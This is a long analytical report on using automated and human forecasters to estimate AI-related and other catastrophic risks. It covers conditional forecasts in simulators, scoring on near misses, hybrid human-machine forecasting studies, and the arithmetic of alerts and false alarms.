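Alexander describes a possible remedy, asking for many conditional forecasts and combining them. In this example, asking separately about flawed and sound models would be enough. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel, but automated forecasts at $1 each would cost about $1,000. At least one company tries something like this, though there are no studies of how well it works. The method also depends on someone having thought of the right variables.

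Causal forecasts are hard to test in the real world, since a company can't both delay a model and release it on time. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use Freeciv, where researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on. Lee, Merrill and Karger (June 2026) described two small trials in the first *ForecastBench-Sim* paper. One turned a civilization into a republic, and the other added 500 gold to a civilization's treasury. They call these demonstrations, not a full test.

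Lee and colleagues' larger study, published in November, used Freeciv to test models on conditional questions. Models made a forecast, learned one new fact, such as that a civilization had lost three cities, and forecast again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how much to adjust, and on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. They did worst when the fact concerned the quantity they were forecasting, such as a loss of cities when the question was about the number of cities.

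No model beat a simple base rate that ignored the new fact. The models also failed to beat the base rate on ordinary mid-range Freeciv questions, so the result may have more to do with the game than with conditional reasoning.

Lee and colleagues tested causal questions with an epidemic simulator containing four populations of 5,000 people. They gave models a report on the first 20 days and asked them to forecast new infections with and without a vaccination campaign on day 21. In the population where the disease spread most slowly, the median number of new infections by day 60 was 2,824 with no vaccine, 1,383 with 25% of people vaccinated, and 55 with 90% vaccinated. All 23 models that gave complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better.

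This is encouraging, but epidemics are a favourable case because textbooks explain how vaccines work. The test included only 24 vaccination questions, and the scores measure how well models predicted infections rather than whether they isolated the vaccine's effect. In the version without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same report. No comparable equations exist for the effect of a new security rule on the theft of model weights.

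Conditional questions also make the shortage of data worse. If the company delays a quarter of its releases, it can never score three-quarters of its forecasts about what happens after a delay. For a 3% risk, it would need roughly 4,600 questions to get the 1,160 it can score.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Many risks depend on what AI systems will be able to do, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated this. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Each of these seven mathematical problems carries a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI used an AI model to solve one of them by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

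Earlier forecasts had put such a result much further away. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had forecast, and the question requires that the AI work independently and that the solution appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

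Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that these errors belong to a wider failure. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress over the previous 18 months the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd includes his own forecasts, which were more optimistic than most:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
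| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but his forecasts often fell between the faster trend and the older one. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

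Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem. A single event forecast at 5% proves little by happening, since such events should happen one time in 20. The 5% forecast also had some basis, because people had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems since the prizes were set up in 2000, which implies a base rate of roughly 4% a year. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared an earlier survey of 352 AI scientists with what had happened six years later, and judged their overall view of progress "just right". Todd also acknowledges that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

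The misses in the table are not independent either. If four independent median forecasts were sound, all four would be too low only one time in 16. But if a single uncertainty, such as whether the faster trend would last, drove all four, they would all be too low almost half the time. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss.

The evidence of a real failure seems strong for technical capabilities, where the errors were large and continued in the same direction after the faster trend had become visible, but it doesn't extend to everything about AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who took trend lines seriously did well on capabilities but worse on politics, geopolitics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI affects the world. A forecaster who responds to the table by making bolder predictions about AI could therefore become less accurate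 about AI regulation.

An automated forecaster may inherit the problem, especially if it is prompted to favour the status quo. It would then underestimate risks that grow with AI's abilities, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's network. The simulated worlds produced the opposite error for rare events, so applying the same correction to every forecast could improve some and worsen others. A risk team should score questions about AI progress separately and check whether the errors keep going in the same direction.

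### Facts that only insiders know

The Navier–Stokes result also depended on information that the public did not have. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the company had seen a "step change" in the performance of an unreleased model, and on 1 September it heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It set the model to work on all the open ones, and AI agents had a solution about 88 hours later. Software took another 17 hours to write the proof in a formal language and check it.

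A forecaster who read every public document in August could not have known how good the model was or that OpenAI would use it this way. An employee who knew both could reasonably have given a much higher probability than 5%. The best evidence about a safety incident at an AI company may also be internal, such as an unexplained login, a failed test or a decision to move a release forward by a month.

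ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments use questions about public events, so neither tests whether a system can use such evidence. The simulated worlds are a slightly closer test, because models have to work from a private report and can't find the answer online. In the Micropolis simulator, 17 of 24 models beat the base rate on events of middling probability, but in Freeciv none did. A company's files are longer and messier than either report, and the most important fact may be missing because nobody wrote it down.

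The company can test whether its internal records improve the forecasts by running the same system on the same questions with and without them. If the forecasts don't improve, either the system can't use the records or the records contain nothing useful. This test works best for questions that resolve often, such as whether a project will meet its deadline or a model will pass a security review. It won't work for a once-in-a-century catastrophe, because there will be no results to compare with the forecasts.

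### Scoring forecasters on near misses

Catastrophes are too rare to score forecasts against, so some researchers propose testing forecasters on more frequent events that may come before them. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) includes such tests in a plan to base AI regulation on automated forecasts. The tests would include predicting the release dates of new models, the benchmark results of unreleased ones, and security incidents short of disaster. Abaluck would also ask forecasters how much a new model can speed up the training of another, which could be an early sign of AI improving itself. On one such task, Anthropic reported a speedup of about 52 times for its Claude Mythos Preview, compared with four times for a skilled person.

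The plan has three stages of validation. Models with inside information should first beat public forecasts of things like release dates, then forecast events more closely related to a catastrophe. In both cases, they should also beat superforecasters or prediction markets on the same questions.

Forecasting release dates tests almost none of the skills needed to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, as Abaluck's example question shows. It asks for the chance of an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least one million people by 1 June 2029, if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. Access to the model must also be a substantial cause of the incident. A forecaster has to estimate the probability of a rare event under a stated condition, judge how far the model would contribute to it, and anticipate the abilities of a future AI.

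Near misses are more relevant, but they test only part of the estimate. If a company has k near misses a year and each has a chance e of becoming a catastrophe, then

chance of a catastrophe in a year = 1 − (1 − e)^k

Suppose two forecasters both correctly predict 20 near misses a year. One puts the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and the other puts it at 1 in 50. Their estimates of the yearly risk of catastrophe are 2% and 33%, yet their records on near misses are identical. Three years without a catastrophe would not show which estimate was right, because even at 1 in 50, the chance of 60 near misses passing without a catastrophe is 30%.

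Accurate forecasts of near misses therefore support a catastrophe estimate only if the forecaster also understands how near misses lead to catastrophes. Todd, for example, expected too large a gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. Even a perfect forecast of the benchmark scores would not have corrected his view of the gap.

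The near misses must also have the same causes as the catastrophe. The rate at which employees click on fraudulent emails may be a good indicator of the risk of an ordinary break-in, but a poor one of the risk that an AI agent copies itself to an outside server. The relationship between near misses and catastrophes has to stay stable too, but a more capable model could turn a formerly harmless mistake into a serious one. And the company has to record near misses consistently, or the number could fall only because staff have stopped reporting them.

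A company can leave less of the chain untested by scoring forecasts of the intermediate steps. For the theft of model weights, it could ask how often an intruder gets into the network, how often an intruder reaches the servers that hold the weights, and how often a large data transfer goes unnoticed for an hour. Its security team can stage attacks to get results for the later steps, though real intruders may be more or less skilled than the team. The company should then publish the final estimate with its parts, marking which rest on scored forecasts and which on judgment, because a single figure would hide the range of possible estimates. For example, if the scored steps imply 40 serious intrusions in ten years and the probability of the last step is a guess between 1% and 10%, the expected number of thefts is between 0.4 and 4.

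## What people and machines achieve together

A company could split a catastrophe estimate into steps whose forecasts can be scored and steps that rely on guesses, then let software forecast the scorable steps and ask people for the guesses. Few risks divide so neatly, and on most questions people and machines could both forecast the same event. In hybrid forecasting, both contribute to the final probability.

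People and machines can work together on a forecast in three ways. Suppose an automated forecaster puts the chance of a safety incident at 12%, while the company's head of security would say 25%. Under advice, the head of security reads the machine's forecast and then decides on a number, perhaps 15%. Under pooling, the two forecast separately and a formula combines their numbers. Under referral, the machine's 12% stands unless a rule sends the question to a person. These arrangements need very different amounts of human time and fail in different ways.

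### SAGE and its statistical models

In 2019, before language models could forecast usefully, IARPA ran one of the largest experiments on hybrid forecasting. In its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 1,085 people worked for eight months on 398 questions about subjects such as politics, disease and prices. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, the system that 547 of the participants used. The other 538 were a control group that saw no machine forecasts.

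SAGE's machine forecasts came mostly from statistical models that extend a series of past numbers, such as an exchange rate or a count of flu cases. About 45% of the questions had a suitable series. SAGE showed these forecasts to some users as advice and also pooled them with people's forecasts to produce the final probability. In the best version, a model's forecast carried as much weight as those of eight average people on questions with a series, and four on the rest.

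That version had a Brier score of 0.3065 on a scale from 0 to 2, about 10% better than the 0.3398 of the best method that used only the control group. But the machine forecasts seem to have contributed little to this gain. The winning version also used forecasts from both groups of people, which roughly doubled the size of its crowd. When Benjamin and colleagues rebuilt the result in steps, SAGE's better way of averaging the control group's forecasts produced 31% of the gain. Adding forecasts from SAGE's own users brought the total to 97%, and adding the models' forecasts supplied the last 3%.

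Many SAGE users had seen the models' forecasts, so the models may also have helped indirectly. On questions with a good model, the combined forecast of users who saw the model's forecast was 6% better than the combined forecast of users who didn't. Including the model's forecast in the combination added another 2–3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

Advice from a model helped only the more skilled users. Forecasts from people who saw a model were slightly less accurate on average than the control group's, but among the best quarter of forecasts they were more accurate. Letting users adjust the model brought no clear benefit, and few of them tried. Good Judgment reports that 100 of its superforecasters beat hybrid systems that combined machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people. This is the company's own account, but it fits the evidence from SAGE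 that forecasters' skill can matter more than whether they use a machine.

### The assistant with bad advice

Language models made a different kind of advice possible, because forecasters could discuss a question with them. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested this in November 2023 with 991 people recruited online. Each person forecast six numbers for the end of December, such as the dollar's value in roubles and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea.

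Schoenegger and colleagues gave one group GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow the habits of superforecasters. A second group used the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

When the researchers asked the assistants directly, the biased one overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the careful one by 20%. Yet both seemed to help their users. Average error, scaled to make the six questions comparable, was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the careful assistant and 0.64 with the biased one.

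One question, about the computing speed of the Bitcoin network, distorted this result. Many people apparently confused the speed with the price of a bitcoin. Users of the biased assistant entered much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. The table shows the results without that question. The last column gives the error of each group's median forecast, the number an organization would normally use.

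| Five questions, without Bitcoin | Average person's error | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Weak assistant (control) | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Careful assistant | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased assistant | 0.47 | 0.28 |

The biased assistant made individuals about 29% more accurate but nearly doubled the error of their combined forecast. Talking to any assistant that discusses numbers probably stops some people from entering wild guesses. This improves the average person's score but does little for the median, which wild guesses barely affect. The assistant also pushed many people in the same wrong direction, which a median can't correct. An organization that checked only whether individual staff forecast better with AI could therefore adopt a tool that makes its published probabilities worse.

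This evidence is fragile because it depends on five questions and on a choice the researchers made after seeing the data. With the Bitcoin question included, the biased assistant's group had the most accurate median. The trial also had no group without an assistant, so it can't show whether the weak assistant helped or hurt. Unlike SAGE, the trial found no sign that skilled forecasters gained more from advice, but it measured skill with only three short questions.

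### When averaging helps

Pooling avoids the shared influence of an assistant, but a formula can still combine two forecasts badly. Suppose a panel and an automated forecaster estimate the same probability, and neither is systematically too high or too low. Let σ₁ be the panel's typical error, σ₂ the machine's, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The error of a simple average is half the sum of the two errors, so its variance is

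(σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂) / 4

If the panel is the more accurate of the two, averaging improves on it only when this is smaller than σ₁², which means

σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂ < 3σ₁²

If their errors are uncorrelated, the machine can be up to 73% less precise than the panel and still help. That limit falls to 30% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 11% at 0.8.

A formula can also give the weaker forecaster less than half the weight. The weight that minimizes the error is

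weight on the machine = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The table gives three cases in which the panel's typical error is 10 percentage points.

| Machine's error | Correlation | Error of simple average | Best weight on machine | Error with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 37% | 8.7 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 10.2 | 23% | 9.3 |
| 15 | 0.8 | 11.9 | none | 10.0 |

A slightly weaker machine with different errors helps even in a simple average. A much weaker one makes the simple average worse than the panel alone, but it still helps if its weight is small. In the last case the machine mostly repeats the panel's mistakes and adds larger ones of its own, so the organization should ignore it. (The formula gives a negative weight, which would be risky to use unless the correlation were known precisely.)

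An organization can't look these quantities up, because nobody observes the true probability of a real event. Researchers usually measure errors against the outcome instead, which makes forecasters look more alike than they are. If a panel and a machine both give 3% to an event that happens, both are off by 97 points however differently they reasoned. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of people and GPT-5 on ForecastBench questions. Shared outcomes probably account for part of that correlation. The data also look odd, since the people's average squared error was 0.514, about twice what they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

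Byun and Wilder show theoretically that an organization that knows how good its people are but is unsure about the machine can be certain of gaining from the machine only in two cases. Either their errors are not positively correlated, or the machine is informative enough, and the people inaccurate enough, to outweigh the errors they share. Asking GPT-5 for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlation on ForecastBench to 0.50 but hardly changed the combined error. On predictions of social science experiments, where the correlation was only 0.22 before the contrarian prompt, combining reduced the error by about 3%, and by about 6% with the prompt.

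### Weaker models that improve stronger forecasts

The best direct evidence on combining language models' forecasts with existing ones supports giving the less accurate forecast a small weight. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) collected 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. They asked four openly available models to forecast the same questions without searching or seeing the existing forecast. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecasts', but combining the two improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%, with an interval from 1.8% to 4.9%.

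Tiwari and colleagues call this relative competence, meaning what a model is worth given the forecast an organization already has. For one model, the combination is

combined forecast = existing forecast + λ × (model's forecast − existing forecast)

The best λ comes from past outcomes and needs no estimate of true probabilities. Let d be the model's forecast minus the existing one, and e the existing forecast minus the outcome. Then

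λ = −average(d × e) / average(d²)

The model gets a positive weight if the existing forecast has tended to be too high when the model's forecast was lower and too low when the model's forecast was higher. The expected improvement in the Brier score is the square of the average of d × e, divided by the average of d².

In an example from the paper, a market puts the chance of an interest-rate cut at 70% and a model puts it at 55%. The models' total weight averaged 0.20 for the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants, which would move the forecast to 67%. It averaged 0.03 for the quarter with the most participants, which would leave the forecast at almost 70%. Adding the models improved INFER's crowd forecasts by about 7% but Polymarket's by under 1%, which could have been chance. This fits the earlier finding by Vaticinus Research that general-purpose models add almost nothing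 to the price in a busy market. An internal risk panel of three people is much more like a small crowd than like Polymarket, so a machine could add more to its forecasts.

The models in this study were old and had no access to news, and the researchers collected their forecasts after the events. A separate test on 1,173 later questions found a similar gain, but its interval included zero. *AIA Forecaster* tested a much stronger system that could search for news, and reports that combining the system's forecasts with the market consensus beat the consensus alone.

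Pooling works best if the machine doesn't see the human forecast first. When Tiwari and colleagues showed models the existing forecast, the value the models could add fell by about half. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that models became 17% to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast. These results are compatible because a model that moves toward a good human forecast will score better by itself but have less to contribute that the people didn't already know.

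A recent review, *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, concludes that hybrid systems often improve accuracy. It also identifies gaps in research on how much people should trust the machine, how to manage correlated forecasts, and how people and machines can keep learning from each other. A hybrid that is more accurate than people working alone can still be less accurate than the machine alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI often did worse than the better of the two working alone.

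### Superforecasters plus AI

Good Judgment has argued consistently that the answer is "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". Now that the best machines forecast about as well as top human forecasters on some tests, simple arithmetic supports part of this claim. For any two forecasts of a yes-or-no question,

Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − (difference between the forecasts)² / 4

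If the two forecasters are equally accurate over many questions, averaging their forecasts gives a better score than either gets alone whenever they disagree, and the improvement depends only on how much they disagree. The score improves by 0.0025 if their forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, and by 0.0004 if they differ by four.

Averaging two forecasts beats the better forecaster only if the gap between the forecasters' scores is less than half the average squared difference between their forecasts. In early 2026 the best systems trailed superforecasters on ForecastBench by 0.017, so an equal average would have helped only if their forecasts typically differed by more than 18 percentage points. With a gap of 0.002, a typical difference of six or seven points is enough, so near parity has made combining them much safer than it was.

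Bots' gains in accuracy have not necessarily made combined human and bot forecasts much better, because equally accurate forecasters may also give similar probabilities. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the Pro Forecasters led the bot team by 1.25 points. The spread of the scores from question to question implies that an equal mix of the two teams' forecasts would have scored only about half a point above the midpoint between them, roughly level with the Pros alone. This is a rough estimate from one tournament, and carefully chosen weights might have done slightly better.

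Good Judgment's posts don't compare superforecasters, AI and the two combined on the same questions. The company says it has not found language models equal to its forecasters in client work, though the sample is small. It also uses AI to generate questions and write reports. "Plus AI" could therefore be good advice for supporting tasks like these, even if the AI's probability estimates add little.

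Any benefit from combining human and machine forecasts may also not last. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where people could still improve on the best programs between about 1994 and 2004, but the programs were much stronger after that. If forecasting follows the same path, the best weight to give the human forecast will shrink toward zero. However, both chess players see the whole board, while a forecasting program may lack information that people inside the organization have. Inside knowledge that never reaches the program will stay valuable however good the program becomes.

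For a routine risk list, an organization has to decide whether a small gain justifies the cost. Ten people updating 100 questions every week cost about $520,000 a year in the earlier estimate. The organization could look for the same diversity in a second automated forecaster from a different supplier, at a small fraction of that price. Superforecasters plus AI may well be the most accurate option, but the case for paying for it is much stronger on the five or ten questions where people have information the machine lacks.

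### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Whether advice helps depends heavily on how people use it. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study of 78 people in California, most of them students or in their twenties and thirties. They worked in teams of three on live Polymarket questions, and each person entered an individual forecast. About half had access to a language model, and Ming sorted these users by how they had worked with it. Scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time would score 25.

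| Forecasters | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 users averaged a score of about 13.6 with AI, barely better than people without AI and far worse than the models alone. Users who checked their own guess against the model did worst, apparently because they used it to confirm what they already believed. This is a concern for any programme that relies on a "human in the loop", because reviewers do roughly the same thing when they check the machine against their own opinion.

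The study is far too small to be conclusive. Teammates discussed the questions, so their forecasts were not independent, and nobody assigned people to a way of working. The nine successful users also scored higher on tests of reasoning, curiosity and intellectual humility, and might have done well with any method. Still, the pattern resembles the one in SAGE, where only skilled forecasters gained from seeing a model.

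Reviewers can also stop thinking for themselves. Ming gave another 30 people a model that asked questions but did not give answers. Those who would probably have copied an answer then scored 14.9, about the same as people without AI. Copying had made people more accurate without improving their own forecasting. Users rated this model one or two out of ten, so a company would struggle to get its staff to use one.

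There is very little direct evidence that forecasters lose skill when they only review a machine's forecasts. Ming recorded brain activity in seven volunteers and found that a measure sometimes associated with mental effort was about 43% lower in those who copied the model. Ming calls the observation opportunistic, and it concerns effort in one session, not ability over time. Nobody seems to have followed a group of forecasters for a year to see whether their unaided accuracy falls once a machine does most of the forecasting.

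There are good reasons to expect reviewers to lose some skill, though. Forecasters improve by committing to a number and later finding out how accurate it was. A reviewer who approves a machine's 12% forecast gets a score for the machine's judgment. If reviewers also see only unusual questions, they miss the ordinary ones they need to learn base rates. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) warns that naive use of AI advice may also undermine the benefits of human diversity and expertise.

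As a simple precaution, an organization can have people record their own probability before they see the machine's, then combine the two with a formula. This gives it a separate record of human accuracy, which it can use to notice a decline and estimate how much weight to give people's forecasts. The method used by Tiwari and colleagues starts adjusting forecasts after 150 resolved questions, which the 100-question organization would accumulate in a little under six months. Recording a guess first would not be enough if people could revise it after seeing the machine's, because Ming's least accurate group also started with their own guesses.

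### Choosing which questions people see

Referral saves the most human time, but it requires a way to recognize the questions where the machine is likely to be wrong. SAGE's best statistical model and best human-only combination had similar average accuracy but did well on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores. Sending each question to whichever was better at it would therefore, in principle, have produced a large gain. Benjamin and colleagues tested many features of the questions and data but found no clear way to tell in advance which would do better.

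Late in the competition, researchers trained a program to predict which machine forecasts would beat the human benchmark. Given one forecast that beat it and one that didn't, the program would rank them correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, it reached 69% at identifying forecasts that were worse than spreading the probability evenly over all the answers. That might be enough to filter out some of the worst forecasts, but not to decide whether a person or a machine should answer each question.

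In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, four models' stated confidence was no better than chance at predicting whether they would beat the existing forecast. The models' past record against that kind of forecast was a better predictor, reaching 68%. Newer models' stated confidence may be more reliable, but an organization should test this before letting a model decide when human help is needed.

Disagreement is another possible signal. In the procedure that Berger and colleagues propose, a person and a machine each give a yes-or-no answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. When each person is right with probability h, the machine is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, the procedure is right with probability

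h² + 2hm(1 − h)

When people who are right 70% of the time work with a machine that is right 80% of the time, their combined accuracy is 82.6%, better than either alone. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the combined accuracy is 86.8%, worse than the machine alone. Adding these people stops helping once the machine is right about 84% of the time.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on six sets of past decisions, including forecasts from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and ForecastBench. It was more accurate than a majority vote of three people in all six, and it needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It did not beat the machine alone in any of them. It is therefore better suited to organizations that must have a person approve every answer, for legal reasons or to keep public trust, than to those that only want the best forecast.

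The procedure also needs changes before it can work on a risk list. If a person's forecast is 3% and the machine's forecast is 20%, both count as No, so the procedure treats them as agreeing. A risk team could instead call in the second person when one probability is more than twice the other. It would then have to test whether the procedure still performs well, since the published results cover only yes-or-no answers.

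### How much human work remains

The table applies each arrangement to the 100-question organization, assuming that a human forecast takes ten minutes, that one disagreement in five needs a second person, and that referral sends someone ten questions a week, each taking half an hour.

| Arrangement | Human forecasts a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Advice: one person decides every question weekly | 5,200 | 867 |
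| Pooling: three people monthly, machine daily | 3,600 | 600 |
| Second person called on disagreement, weekly | 6,240 | 1,040 |
| Referral: ten questions a week | 520 | 260 |

All four come on top of the roughly 400 hours for writing and resolving questions and maintaining the software.

Machine advice saves the least labour, because a person still has to decide every number. It could even add work if people take time to read the machine's reasoning. An extra five minutes per forecast would raise the total from 867 hours to 1,300. The programme also remains vulnerable to attrition, because a question isn't updated when nobody looks at it.

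When Benjamin and colleagues simulated dropout by deleting random users from SAGE's data, the combined forecast lost less accuracy if it included the machine models. If one of the three panel members leaves, the machine still produces a daily forecast, and the formula can give it more weight. The human forecasts could be up to a month old, so their weight should fall as they age. SAGE kept only the latest 40% of the forecasts on each question and gave less weight to the older ones among them.

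An organization can also reduce the number of human forecasts by assigning them more carefully. In another simulation, Benjamin and colleagues removed the least accurate forecasters as results came in and limited the number of forecasts on popular questions. This cut the total by 62%, and the average Brier score improved slightly, from 0.397 to 0.375. Internal panels are much smaller than SAGE's crowd and can drop fewer people, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

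Referral reduces the forecasting work to about a seventh of a full-time job. If ten employees share it, each makes one forecast a week, usually on a question that a person or machine has marked as difficult. At that rate, an employee would need several years to build a record long enough to show whether their forecasts are better than the machine's.

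## From forecast to action in labs and governments

A forecast helps an organization only if someone uses it, so a monitoring programme needs an operating loop. Staff or software scan for signals, turn them into questions, forecast the answers and compare each forecast with an alert threshold, set as a probability or a change in probability. If a forecast reaches the threshold, someone carries out a response agreed in advance, and the team later reviews the result. The table follows one warning through this loop at an AI company.

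| Step | Example | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | A security firm reports attacks on a cloud supplier that the company uses | Software |
| Write a question | Will an intruder reach the servers that hold the model weights by 30 June? | Software drafts, a person approves |
| Forecast | 2% last week, 5% today | Software, with people on the hardest questions |
| Compare | The threshold for this question is 4% | Software |
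| Act | The head of security suspends the supplier's access | A person |
| Review | In July, the team scores the forecast and judges the response | A person, with help from software |

The slowest step limits how fast a company can respond to a forecast. If software forecasts every day but only a monthly committee can suspend a supplier, the company takes about 15 days on average to act on a warning. With weekly forecasts and a duty officer who acts within a day, the average delay is four or five days. The company with the monthly committee would gain much more from appointing a duty officer than from buying a faster forecaster.

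The review is difficult because a successful response changes the outcome. Suppose ten alerts warn of events that each have a 30% chance of happening, and the company's responses halve that chance. On average, 1.5 of the events will happen instead of three, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster will appear to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. The team should therefore score the questions on which it acted separately from the rest. Otherwise it might wrongly lower its forecasts and miss the next warning.

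### Sentinel's weekly forecasts

Sentinel, a small non-profit that watches for global catastrophes, carries out the first half of this loop in public. According to Sentinel's description of its newsletter, its software parses millions of news items a week, and language models do the initial sorting. A team of human forecasters then discusses the most important items and sets the probabilities.

In the issue of 20 April 2026, Sempere (2026) reported the team's forecasts on cyberattacks. Anthropic had recently said that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release, and banks were examining the risks. The forecasters gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year. They cited three email worms from the early 2000s as precedents. The question does not specify whose estimate of the damage would count, which could make it hard to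 resolve.

Sempere also gave a range of 5% to 25%, which appears to run from the lowest individual estimate to the highest. An insurer with an alert threshold of 10% would have had to respond to the combined forecast of 14%, even though at least one forecaster put the risk at 5%.

A combined forecast can also hide one forecaster's alarm. The same issue put the chance of a US civil war by 2030 at 1.6%, or 2% if an agreement among states to elect the president by national popular vote took effect. One forecaster's estimate rose from 2.5% to 7%, but the combined number hardly moved. To catch such warnings, a programme needs a second rule, such as asking for a written explanation whenever one forecaster differs sharply from the others.

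Sentinel's latest published budget figures appear to be those in a November 2025 funding appeal by its leaders, rai and NunoSempere (2025), in *Sentinel*. At the time, it employed five part-time forecasters for about $85,000 a year in total and spent about $500 a month on language models. The forecasters' pay was about a sixth of the estimated $520,000 for ten people to update 100 questions every week. However, they accepted below-market pay because they believed in the mission, so a company would probably have to pay more for the same team.

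Sentinel keeps its model costs down by sorting material in stages. A shallow scan of 100,000 Reddit forums at about 50 cents each would cost $50,000, but a cheap model can make the first pass and send only the promising material to an expensive one. Sentinel's leaders also wanted forecasters to spend less time on individual topics and more on deciding what the software should watch.

Sentinel reported a Brier score of 0.1777 but had no measure of how difficult its questions were, which makes the score nearly impossible to interpret. If 23% of the events happened, a forecaster who always answered 23% would have scored about the same. If 10% happened, a forecaster who always answered 10% would have scored 0.09, much better than Sentinel. If 40% happened, a forecaster who always answered 40% would have scored 0.24, and Sentinel's score would look good. Sentinel could make its score interpretable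 by publishing the share of its questions that resolved Yes, or by running an automated forecaster on the same questions.

The loop is weakest where a forecast should lead to action. Sentinel gave emergency response less attention in 2025 because it lacked money, although its leaders thought much of their impact depended on what happened after a warning. They wanted $130,000 for an alert system, $150,000 a year for a head of emergency response, $100,000 for a fund that could pay out within 24 hours, and $45,000 for three drills. The total, $425,000, was five times what Sentinel was paying its forecasters.

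Sentinel's weekly brief had 3,936 subscribers, and its leaders say people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the US government read it. They don't give an example of a reader who changed a decision because of it. The 39 paying subscribers brought in $26,100 a year, less than a third of the forecasters' pay, so Sentinel depends on donors.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

An organization that sets alert thresholds for a long list of unlikely events should expect most of its alerts to be false. Suppose each of the 100 questions in the running example has a 1% chance of coming true in a given month. The forecasting system raises an alert before 80% of the events that happen, and it also raises one on 5% of the questions where nothing happens. In an average month,

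true alerts = 100 × 1% × 80% = 0.8

false alerts = 100 × 99% × 5% = 4.95

Only 14% of the alerts are true. Over a year, the team receives about 69 alerts, 59 of them false, and two or three events happen without warning.

If each alert takes four hours to investigate, the team spends about 276 hours a year on alerts, including nearly 240 on false ones. That adds about two-thirds to the 408 hours the organization already needs to write questions and maintain the system. The organization can manage the extra hours, but the effect on staff may be worse than the lost time. In 45% of months, every alert will be false. Ten alerts take nearly two months to arrive, and there is a 22% chance that all ten are false. After a run like that, a busy employee could reasonably start skimming alerts. If the employee ignores half of them, the programme's real detection rate falls from 80% to 40% with no change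 in the software.

The proportion of true alerts is much lower for rarer events. If the monthly chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, only about one alert in 63 is true.

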